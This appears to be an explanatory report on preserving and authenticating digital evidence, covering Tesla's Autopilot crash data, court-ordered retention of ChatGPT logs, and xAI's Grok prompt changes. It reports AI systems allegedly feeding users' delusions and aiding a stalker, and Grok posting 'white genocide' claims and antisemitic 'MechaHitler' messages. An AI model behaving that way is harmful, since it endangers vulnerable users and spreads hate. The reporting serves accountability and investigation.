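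McGee's car completed the upload within about three minutes. Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receipt, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy, according to Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post report, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. Unlinking a file removes its directory entry and frees its space, but the contents stay on the chip until other data overwrites them. Teslas routinely did this after sending a snapshot, so the unlinking is not evidence that anyone was hiding something.

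### The police request and the service centre

Most of what is known about the police request comes from trial testimony reported in Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*. The article is openly hostile to Tesla, so its quotations are more useful than its conclusions about motive.

In May 2019, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol, who was investigating the death, asked one of Tesla's lawyers whether he needed a subpoena to get the crash data. Riso testified that the lawyer said no and dictated what to put in a letter instead. Tesla sent call logs and other data from the car's entertainment system, and a copy of the owner's manual, but not the snapshot. Electrek concludes that the lawyer worded the letter to leave out the snapshot. The testimony establishes who chose the wording, but not whether the lawyer knew that Tesla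 had the snapshot.

In June, Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where the lawyer had arranged for a technician to help. The media control unit ran the centre screen, and the Autopilot control unit held the unlinked snapshot. The technician plugged the media unit into another Tesla, copied some data to Riso's thumb drive and told Riso that the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that the Autopilot unit had stayed off throughout the visit. But Tesla eventually acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during that time, and withdrew the technician's testimony on this point.

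Whether someone switched the unit on matters because starting a computer changes what is stored on it. The operating system writes new logs and temporary files, and it may install updates. Any of these can permanently overwrite the data left from an unlinked file. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that powering up the Autopilot unit launched several automatic processes of this kind. Riso testified about the evidence, "I did not let it out of my sight." Keeping the unit in sight was good physical custody, but it could not protect the data once the unit had power.

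### Tesla's search

The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023. By Tesla's account, its staff found video from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. Tesla's system normally lists each incoming snapshot in an index under the identification number of the car's Autopilot unit, and labels the unpacked files on its storage servers with a number for the trip. The staff searched the index and the servers for these numbers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

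This mistake is understandable, but the search didn't justify the conclusion. A file can exist without an index entry if the indexing step failed or if someone later removed the entry. The car's record of the upload could have settled the question, but Tesla said it had no access to the car's computers because the Highway Patrol still had them.

At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had no log data beyond what it had already produced. The data it had produced was presumably genuine and unaltered, but it was incomplete. The plaintiffs could not use the documents Tesla had given them to show that data was missing.

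### Imaging the chip

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both units from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. The plaintiffs were consulting a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from wrecked Teslas. The hacker strongly opposed Tesla's proposal and told Thadani and Siddiqui that someone who wanted to destroy the evidence would suggest exactly that. Tesla may simply have thought it the quickest way to look, but switching the unit on risked destroying the evidence whatever Tesla's motive.

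After long negotiations, the plaintiffs' side got a bit-for-bit image of the unit's flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. An ordinary copy would have missed the snapshot, because it includes only the files listed in the directory and the snapshot was no longer listed. The image also captured the space that the directory listed as free. An examiner can search that space for leftover file records and contents, and reassemble the file if nothing has overwritten it.

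Greentheonly did the first analysis in a Starbucks near Miami airport in October 2024, on a laptop with a flash drive containing the copy. Working from a copy put neither the chip nor the original data at risk. Within minutes, the hacker found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts recovered the whole package and made their own augmented video from it.

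Tesla called the recovery methods "unconventional and untested", an objection that echoes the *Daubert* test for expert evidence. Greentheonly did not testify, so Moore had to explain the recovery to the jury. The method could also be checked unusually well, because Tesla turned out to have its own copy of the data.

### What a name, a path and a hash can prove

According to Electrek, Moore found a record of the deleted file in the chip's unallocated space. The file was called "snapshot_collision_airbag‑deployment.tar", and the record included its SHA-1 hash and the exact path on Tesla's servers where the car had sent it.

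The name indicates that the car had packaged data because an airbag deployed. The path identifies where the upload was supposed to go, which gave investigators a place to look without relying on the index Tesla had searched. Neither proves that the upload arrived, since a computer can record a destination and then lose its connection, but the confirmation from Tesla's server does.

If Tesla produces a TAR file whose SHA-1 hash matches the one on the chip, the file is identical to the one the car hashed in 2019. An examiner can check the package reassembled from the chip the same way, and a match would show that no part of it is missing. But no one can recover a lost file's contents from its hash. If both copies had been lost, the plaintiffs could have proved that Tesla once had a crash file, but not what the car had detected.

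SHA-1 is an older hash function with known collisions, but this weakness does little to undermine a match in this case. To produce a collision, an attacker prepares two files together and adjusts them until their hashes match. To exploit one here, someone would have had to shape the snapshot's contents before the car computed its hash, within minutes of an unplanned crash. Replacing the snapshot after the crash would require a second preimage, a different file that matches the hash of a file the attacker did not create. Finding one is much harder than producing a collision, and no practical way to do it for SHA-1 is publicly known.

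It would matter more if a company had plenty of time to write a record and knew it might later want to replace it, because the company could prepare two versions in advance. An examiner who receives a file today should also compute a SHA-256 hash, so that any later change to the file can be detected. Neither hash function can show that the car's sensors were accurate.

Tesla's server records provided confirmation from outside the car. Electrek reports access logs showing that Tesla had stored the file since 18:16 Pacific time on the day of the crash. That is 21:16 in Florida, two minutes after the crash time given by Thadani and Siddiqui. Electrek's dates for later events are less reliable. It says the file name and hash were found in February or March 2025, and that Tesla admitted having the data in May, under threat of a sanctions hearing. But the judge had already ruled on sanctions on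 14 April 2025, and the ruling records Tesla's admission that it had had the data from the start of discovery. Tesla may have handed over some of the access logs later.

### Mistake or concealment

The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat it as settled that Autopilot was defective. They argued that Tesla had steered the police away from the snapshot, and that it had tried to delete the copy on its servers and to delete or overwrite the one in the car. Because the data had survived, the dispute was mainly about whether Tesla had disobeyed orders to produce evidence, not about spoliation.

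The U.S. District Court refused both requests. Bloom had reviewed the depositions and was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld data or tried to destroy it. Tesla could have searched more carefully, and Bloom called its failure negligent. The plaintiffs had the full data three months before trial, so their case had not suffered, but they had spent a lot of time and money getting the data. Bloom ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs for the recovery and testing, including lawyers' and experts' fees. Tesla had already offered to reimburse them.

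Tesla's lawyer Joel Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" and called the episode a ridiculous "perfect storm". At trial, Smith argued that Tesla had no reason to hide the data because it helped the company's case, showing that an attentive driver would have had time to stop. This argument has some merit, although the plaintiffs used the same data against Tesla. Tesla also said it had produced similar data in other lawsuits, which fits an isolated failure better than a general policy of concealment.

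The history of the server copy is harder to explain. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it. Yet Bloom found that Tesla had possessed the snapshot all along, and Electrek reports that Tesla eventually produced the file untouched. Perhaps someone deleted one copy or an index entry and the underlying files remained, but this is a guess. A complete custody log for the server would show who deleted what and when, and might show why the index search failed.

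### What the recovered data showed

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) lists the facts both sides agreed on before trial. Autopilot was engaged to some degree as the car approached the junction. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit for that road. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and did not brake automatically. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot aborted and displayed a visual alert.

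The table puts the reported distances and times on one scale. The conversions assume a steady 62 mph, or about 91 feet per second.

| Event | Distance from impact | Time before impact | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction visible to an attentive driver | At least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds | McGee's testimony, in the U.S. District Court's order |
| Radar detects the Tahoe | Over 350 feet | 3.8 seconds | Plaintiffs' claim, in the U.S. District Court's sanctions order |
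| Augmented video shows a vehicle detected | 170 feet | 1.9 seconds | Thadani and Siddiqui |
| Autopilot aborts | 150 feet | 1.65 seconds | Agreed by both sides, in the U.S. District Court's order |
| Augmented video shows a pedestrian detected | 116 feet | 1.3 seconds | Thadani and Siddiqui |

These figures help explain why both sides liked the video. McGee would have had about 11 seconds to see the junction, which supports Tesla's argument that the driver caused the crash. But the car had detected what was in front of it and was still planning a path through the Tahoe. An alert less than two seconds before impact would have done little for a driver looking at the floor, though an earlier one might have helped.

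The two sides disputed some facts even with the data. Electrek quotes the plaintiffs' lawyer saying the snapshot showed McGee's hands off the wheel. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said the car had detected hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds. Tesla also counted one audible and four visual alerts in the final 75 seconds, while the plaintiffs emphasised that none was a warning to take over immediately. Parties can dispute what a sensor reading means and which alerts should count even when the file is complete and unaltered.

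### The verdict and the jury

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

The data could have influenced the verdict as evidence of what the car detected, which bears on whether Autopilot was defective. Hearing how it disappeared may also have made jurors angry with Tesla. In its post-trial motion, Tesla complained that three witnesses had testified only about the handling of the data. According to Tesla, the judge ruled that the handling was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla argued that this evidence was also irrelevant to the defect claims,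 and so inflammatory that it had tainted the whole trial.

The motion quotes Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, who told the press that the jury understood the punitive damages to be for a cover-up. An anonymous person familiar with the case told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect. Neither was on the jury, so it is unknown how much the missing data added to the award.

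Bloom rejected Tesla's motion in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes a carmaker for a reckless driver's misuse of a safety feature. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) challenges the $200 million award.

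The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cap would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry dated 9 July 2026.

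### Who controlled the evidence

For more than five years, Tesla controlled the only complete copy of the snapshot that anyone could open without forensic work. It also controlled the index, the access logs and the tools for turning the files into a video. The police and the families had to rely on Tesla to tell them whether the file existed, and a wrong answer could mislead them equally whether it was an honest mistake or a lie.

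The plaintiffs obtained the crash data because the Highway Patrol kept the hardware, nothing overwrote the deleted file, and they found someone who knew how to recover it. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to its cars' crash data, and that it could no longer be recovered after a similar accident.

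## ChatGPT conversations as evidence: court-ordered retention and disputed logs

Unlike the car in *Benavides*, a user's phone or laptop often holds no recoverable copy of a ChatGPT conversation. The main record stays on OpenAI's servers until the user deletes it or OpenAI's retention period ends. The largest dispute so far over preserving these conversations arose in a copyright case.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models. Other publishers brought similar suits, and all of them now file together as the News Plaintiffs. They also claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its answers, so ChatGPT's output logs, the stored records of its conversations with users, are evidence of how often this happens.

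### The erased searches

OpenAI let the publishers inspect its training data on computers that it controlled, in a single room in San Francisco. The News Plaintiffs (2026) say that in November 2024 OpenAI engineers erased all the programs and search results the publishers had stored on one of these computers. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says instead that the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times should not have used for storage. OpenAI says no data was lost and the Times only had to rerun its searches.

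These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The training data survived, so the publishers could repeat the work, but they lost time and the record of what they had already found. Neither side describes the erasure as deliberate. The publishers' results were vulnerable because they were stored on a machine that OpenAI administered, apparently without a second copy. OpenAI has in turn accused the Times of deleting evidence of how the newspaper's staff used OpenAI's models.

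### What ordinary deletion leaves behind

OpenAI normally keeps a consumer's ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them. It then erases the server copy within 30 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs*. Requests that other software sends to the same models through an application programming interface (API) follow different rules.

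| Type of conversation | What normally happens to it | What an investigator may find |
|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chat | OpenAI keeps it until the user deletes it | The account history, an export and the server log |
| Chat the user deleted | It leaves the account at once and the servers within 30 days | The server copy for a few weeks, and any earlier screenshot or export |
| Temporary chat | It never enters the account history, and OpenAI deletes it after about 30 days | The server copy for a few weeks, and any screenshot |
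| Ordinary API request | The provider usually deletes it after about 30 days | Logs kept by the customer's own software |
| API request under a zero-retention agreement | The provider does not store the text | Only the customer's records |
| Business account | The customer's administrators usually control retention | Whatever the customer kept |

The News Plaintiffs said OpenAI told them that it did not have possession, custody or control of the logs from ChatGPT's enterprise version. An investigator may therefore have to ask the employer or the app maker for logs before asking the AI company.

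OpenAI also compresses older logs for long-term storage. The News Plaintiffs say that after the Times sued, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations on at least 24 occasions, which made them unsearchable. Compressed logs are expensive to use, but a company can still unpack them, while it may be unable to recover deleted ones. The News Plaintiffs' phrase "deleted or compressed" covers both, so it is hard to tell how much evidence no longer exists.

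### The order to stop deleting

The publishers asked the court for a preservation order in January 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked why OpenAI couldn't separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do either voluntarily. On 13 May 2025, Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *Order*).

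LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve?* (2025) lists temporary chats and API responses among the data covered by the court's retention order. FAUN.dev's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, which summarises OpenAI's public statement, says the order excluded Enterprise and Edu customers and API users with zero-retention agreements. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the order could still drive paying API customers to competitors.

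OpenAI argued that the deleted conversations would add little to the tens of billions it already had. Wang was not convinced that the deleted conversations were like the retained ones. She had described a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes everything. In her second *Order* (2025), of 16 May, she refused to lift the duty to keep deleted conversations while this question was unresolved.

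Deleted conversations can make ChatGPT appear to reproduce articles less often than it did. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 conversations reproduce an article, and users delete 100 of the 1,000, including 10 of those 20. The remaining 900 contain 10 such conversations, so the rate appears to be 1.1% instead of 2%. A larger sample of the 900 would estimate the 1.1% more precisely but would not correct the error.

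Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang said at a hearing on 27 May that the order was "not forever". District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The inference is plausible, but nobody had yet shown how common such deletions were.

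The duty to save new data lasted about four and a half months. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving the logs of accounts associated with 89 listed website domains, wherever the users were. Most of the domains look like small news sites, which the publishers presumably suspected of using ChatGPT to copy their work. The agreement did not change either side's rights under Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic evidence.

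### The sample of 20 million

OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024, and eventually accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. If one conversation in a million reproduced an article, a random sample of 120 million would contain about 120 examples, and a sample of 20 million would contain about 20, which is enough for a rough estimate of the rate.

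OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample. It offered to search for conversations involving the publishers' work and produce only those, but Wang rejected the offer, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In November 2025 she ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026.

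OpenAI's first version, produced in December 2025, had more than 19 billion redactions, nearly 1,000 per conversation. An AI tool had applied them, and Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a more readable version on 22 January 2026, a week before the end of fact discovery. The News Plaintiffs say even this version hides some of their names and web domains, which makes it harder to search for copied articles.

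OpenAI had also replaced some of the originally selected conversations. The News Plaintiffs say it replaced over a million (5%) because they had been deleted, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They round the total to 10%, although the second group is only 3.7% of the sample. Replacing even 8 or 9% of the sample could bias the result if the replacements differ from the originals. The plaintiffs argue that they do differ, and that the sample now contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched online articles to answer a question.

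### The sanctions dispute in 2026

The publishers had other reasons to distrust OpenAI's account of its logs. The company had told the court that it had no way to search the content of a large set of conversations. Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had given five sworn statements, testified for a second time in April 2026. According to the News Plaintiffs, he admitted that OpenAI could search output logs and had datasets of 78 million and 10 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had assembled the larger one by June 2023.

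OpenAI's earlier statements may be narrower than the publishers make them sound. A tool that searches 78 million prepared conversations may not work on tens of billions of compressed ones. Still, the existence of the smaller collections was relevant to the long negotiation about sampling. OpenAI later said that the larger dataset had been on one of the inspection machines since April 2025. If so, the publishers had access to it for a year without knowing what it was. Wang had already ordered the company to produce 88 million older logs in March 2026, while putting off a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

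The News Plaintiffs filed a new sanctions motion on 9 July 2026. They want Wang to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, and to treat it as established that ChatGPT substantially and systematically reproduces their work. They also want the jury told that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. The loss of already selected conversations seems the most serious part of their case, because they blame it on deletions that continued while the May order was in force. The exact dates will matter because any deletion after 26 September 2025 came after the general duty had ended, though other duties to preserve evidence still applied.

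The motion's claim that OpenAI took no steps to comply with the May order looks overstated. The October agreement, which the publishers signed, refers to "segregated data tables" that OpenAI created in response to the order. OpenAI may have saved some categories of data and missed others.

OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also called its actions routine discovery practice in a heavily litigated case. Wang does not appear to have ruled on the motion. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the wider copyright dispute was also awaiting a summary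 judgment ruling in November.

### Privacy against preservation

Almost none of the people who tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and jobs had anything to do with this lawsuit. In a letter of 14 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) told Wang that her order overrode legal, contractual, regulatory and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. Users who chose temporary chats because they would soon be deleted did not get the deletion OpenAI had promised.

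The publishers called this concern a pretext when OpenAI raised it again over the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2025). In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI. Collecting less data would protect users better, but it would also leave investigators with less evidence when something went wrong.

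Stein found the privacy interest weaker than in a wiretap case because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. That reasoning is less convincing for deleted chats that OpenAI kept only because a court ordered it to.

Sampling is one way courts can reduce the intrusion, because it exposes fewer people. It can help estimate how often something happens, but it is nearly useless for investigating a single incident. If OpenAI holds 20 billion conversations, a random sample of 20 million has a one in a thousand chance of including any particular conversation.

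Segregating the saved data keeps it out of ordinary business use. In public answers to users, reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman raises privacy concerns over judge's order* (2025), OpenAI describes a separate secure system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access. This limits who can read the chats, but a hacker could still steal them or another court demand them.

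De-identification removes names and other personal details, but the rest of a conversation may still identify the user. OpenAI (2025), objecting to production of the sample, cited the law professor Paul Ohm's 2010 article on the failures of anonymisation. In 2006, AOL published search records with numbers in place of names, and Times reporters identified one user from her searches. A protective order reduces this risk by restricting who may see the data and what they may do with it. De-identification also removes the link between a conversation and an account. That link hardly matters for measuring copyright infringement, but an injury case depends on knowing who was talking to the chatbot.

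For a single incident, a targeted hold on the accounts involved is much less intrusive than keeping everyone's data, but it only works if someone identifies those accounts and requests the hold before the data is deleted. Companies could also store a hash of each conversation instead of its text, and use the hash to verify any copy that survives elsewhere.

### Deaths, violence and access to the logs

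Families sometimes find the conversations themselves. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their complaint drew on long ChatGPT conversations they had found on his phone. OpenAI responded in November that the complaint quoted selected portions that needed more context, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

A family with the user's unlocked phone can, without asking the company, read what the user could see, but will miss anything the user had already deleted. The family also chooses which passages to quote. The company can produce the whole account history and technical details that the phone never received, but it is the defendant and decides what to extract. Comparing the two copies can help show what either side left out.

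The estate of Suzanne Adams had less evidence of what ChatGPT wrote. Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, after long conversations with ChatGPT. He had posted videos of some of these conversations online. The estate sued in December 2025 and said OpenAI had declined to provide the full chat history. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. The estate could use the public videos to show that ChatGPT had encouraged some of Soelberg's delusions, but not to establish what ChatGPT wrote in the conversations he never posted.

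In April 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that ChatGPT had fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. She didn't have his phone or account. In *Complaint*, Doe (2026) says she relied on reports he had generated and sent to her, his descriptions of the chats, and emails with OpenAI on which he had copied her. He had also shared a screenshot showing a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". The title is alarming, particularly alongside his threats, but it doesn't show what he asked or how ChatGPT replied.

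In *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), Doe asked a San Francisco court to order OpenAI to preserve and produce the man's complete chat logs and account activity. OpenAI's automated safety system had flagged the account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025, and the company had deactivated it, then restored it. OpenAI suspended the account again after Doe sued but, according to Doe, would not provide the logs. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts, but did not mention the logs.

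Doe had a strong reason to want the chat logs quickly, since a court had just ordered the man's release from custody. But he was not a defendant, and giving someone's full chat history to an opponent is a much more serious step than preserving it. A court could order the account's records preserved immediately, then hear from the user before deciding who may read them. State investigators have stronger tools than victims do. In the same week, Florida's attorney general announced that his office would subpoena OpenAI over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University.

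### One exchange, three records

Suppose a woman in New York takes warfarin, a blood thinner. At 9:14 pm on 3 March 2026 she asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen. It says yes, and she later suffers serious bleeding, which this combination makes more likely. She has a screenshot and an account export, and the company has a server log.

| | Screenshot | Account export | Server log |
|---|---|---|---|
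| Prompt | The words on the screen, perhaps without earlier messages | The saved conversation, including earlier messages | The text received and the account that sent it, but not who was typing |
| Output | What she saw, if the image is genuine | The saved reply, and possibly other versions she generated | What the model generated, even if a filter removed it before she saw it |
| Time | At most the phone's clock when she took the screenshot | Usually a time for each message | The server's time for the request and reply |
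| Model | At most the name shown in the app | Often a short model label | The exact version and settings, if the company recorded them |
| Hidden instructions | Nothing | Usually little or nothing | The system prompt and any retrieved text, if the company saved them |

A screenshot is the easiest record of a ChatGPT conversation to fake. Anyone can change the words on a web page with the browser's built-in developer tools and then take a real screenshot of the altered page. Checking the image for signs of editing would find nothing wrong. A data export is harder to dismiss, but the user could still edit the file. The user's lawyer should have an independent examiner download the export from the account and hash it immediately.

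Investigators can learn the most from the server log, but they need someone who knows the system to explain it. OpenAI told the publishers in March 2025 that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. The company's witness would have to show, for example, whether a model label identified the version that answered or only the product the user had selected. A log in universal time would put this exchange at 02:14 on 4 March, and a reader who overlooked the time zone might mistake it for a different conversation.

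Suppose the screenshot shows "Yes, that's safe" and the company's log shows "No, avoid ibuprofen". The user may have altered the image, or she may have asked the chatbot to regenerate its answer and the company extracted only the second version. An export that contains both replies would explain the mismatch. If it contains only the "No" reply, the examiner should ask for every request from that account around 9:14, including any reply that a filter removed.

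Earlier messages can change the meaning of a genuine answer. The woman might have told the chatbot to answer only yes or no, or that her doctor had approved the combination. In the copyright case, OpenAI likewise asked for the prompts behind an exhibit in which ChatGPT appeared to copy Times articles (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI accuses the Times of manipulating prompts to force the copying. A copied article would prove that the model could reproduce it, but without the prompts nobody could tell whether an ordinary user was likely to get the same result.

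## Which instructions and which model: Grok's prompt changes and attempts to re-run models

A user had typed the prompts that OpenAI wanted from the Times. A company's own instructions to its model can matter as much, and they are harder for outsiders to get. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, went badly wrong twice in mid-2025, and both times xAI blamed changes to its own instructions or code.

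### The change of 14 May 2025

On 14 May, Grok began answering posts on unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide", the false claim that there is an organised campaign to kill white South Africans. xAI, quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM PST. IT-Online reports that the change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said broke its internal policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process.

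Nobody outside xAI could check this account. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that the company neither named the person who made the change nor published the altered text. The only public version of the wording appeared in Grok's replies to users, which described an instruction to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real". Language models can make up their instructions, so these replies are weak evidence of what the prompt contained.

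Even the time of the change is uncertain by an hour. xAI gave it as "3:15 AM PST", but California was on daylight time in May. The change was at 11:15 UTC if xAI meant standard time, and at 10:15 UTC if it meant local time. From this timestamp alone, an investigator could not tell whether replies Grok posted between 10:15 and 11:15 UTC came before or after the change.

xAI promised to stop employees from changing prompts without a review, to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock, and to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code along with its history. It had reason to act. Engadget notes that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when the chatbot briefly censored some sources.

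### The line missing from GitHub

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". An explanation later posted on the bot's account, and reproduced by Willison (2025), traced the behaviour to three lines of instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. Grok therefore tended to join in when a thread was full of hate speech. xAI also blamed an update to code upstream of the language model, and said the update had been live for 16 hours.

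xAI said it had identified the three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system, run it again and see whether the behaviour goes away. This is a good method, but the result depends on running the same model with the same thread and the same remaining instructions, and only xAI could do that.

By July, outsiders could compare xAI's explanation with one record, the prompt history on GitHub. Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness did not appear in that history. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison suggested making it update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

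The gap has at least two innocent explanations. Someone may have forgotten to upload a version, or the code update may have brought back old instructions that xAI had dropped before it began publishing. In the second case, the repository held the current file, but the bot was receiving something else. Concealment seems less likely, since xAI itself quoted the missing line. But an investigator who relied on GitHub alone would have worked from the wrong instructions.

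Investigators cannot rely on asking the model for its prompt. Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the chatbot, refused to reveal its prompt and responded that it had been instructed not to. He added that the refusal might be a display fault, because the prompt seemed to contain formatting tags that the app failed to show. In another user's test the model did print a prompt, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it was Heavy's own or the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a web search.

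### What a public version history proves

GitHub repositories use Git, which stores each new version of a set of files as a "commit". Each commit's identifier is a hash computed from the files, the author's name, the date and the previous commit's identifier. If xAI edited a prompt in an old commit, the identifiers of that commit and all later ones would change, and anyone who had already copied the repository could show the difference. The history is therefore good evidence of what xAI published and how the text changed.

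Commit dates are less reliable, because Git takes them from the committer's computer and the committer can set any date. GitHub's own record of when an upload arrived is more reliable, as is a copy that an outsider saved at the time.

Neither can show that Grok was using the published text. The repository and the live service are separate systems, and a person at xAI had to copy the prompt from one to the other. xAI describes the repository as holding prompts for both its chat assistant and the @grok bot, and GitHub lists its main language as Jinja, a language for writing templates. Software fills in the blanks in a template for each request, for example with the date or the available tools, so even an up-to-date file is not the text that the model received.

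To connect the two, xAI would need to log a hash of the complete instructions with every reply. An investigator could then fill in the published template, hash the result and check it against the log. Without such a log, the repository passes the integrity test but is not shown to be an authentic record of the instructions Grok received on 8 July.

### The European Commission's retention order

In early January 2026, after Grok had produced sexual images of minors, the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of 2026. The order was preventive, and the Commission had not yet opened an investigation, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*. The Commission issued the order under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms (CADE's *European Commission orders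 X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*). A year earlier, it had issued a similar order about X's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see (Digital Watch's *EU instructs X to keep all Grok chatbot records*).

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X over Grok. The Commission was sensible to issue the retention order first, because a company that learns of an investigation before it has a duty to keep its records could delete them.

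But a retention order can only preserve records that still exist. This one came nearly eight months after the "white genocide" replies and six months after the "MechaHitler" posts. If X or xAI deleted request logs after 30 days, the exact text that Grok received in those incidents was gone long before the order. If the software never saved the filled-in prompt, there was no record of it to preserve. The order expires at the end of this month unless the Commission extends it.

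### Why a second run can give a different answer

When the records are gone, the obvious alternative is replay, but at least six things can make it fail.

The most familiar reason a re-run can produce different output is random sampling. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one. The draws depend on a seed, the number that starts the random number generator, and services often don't record it.

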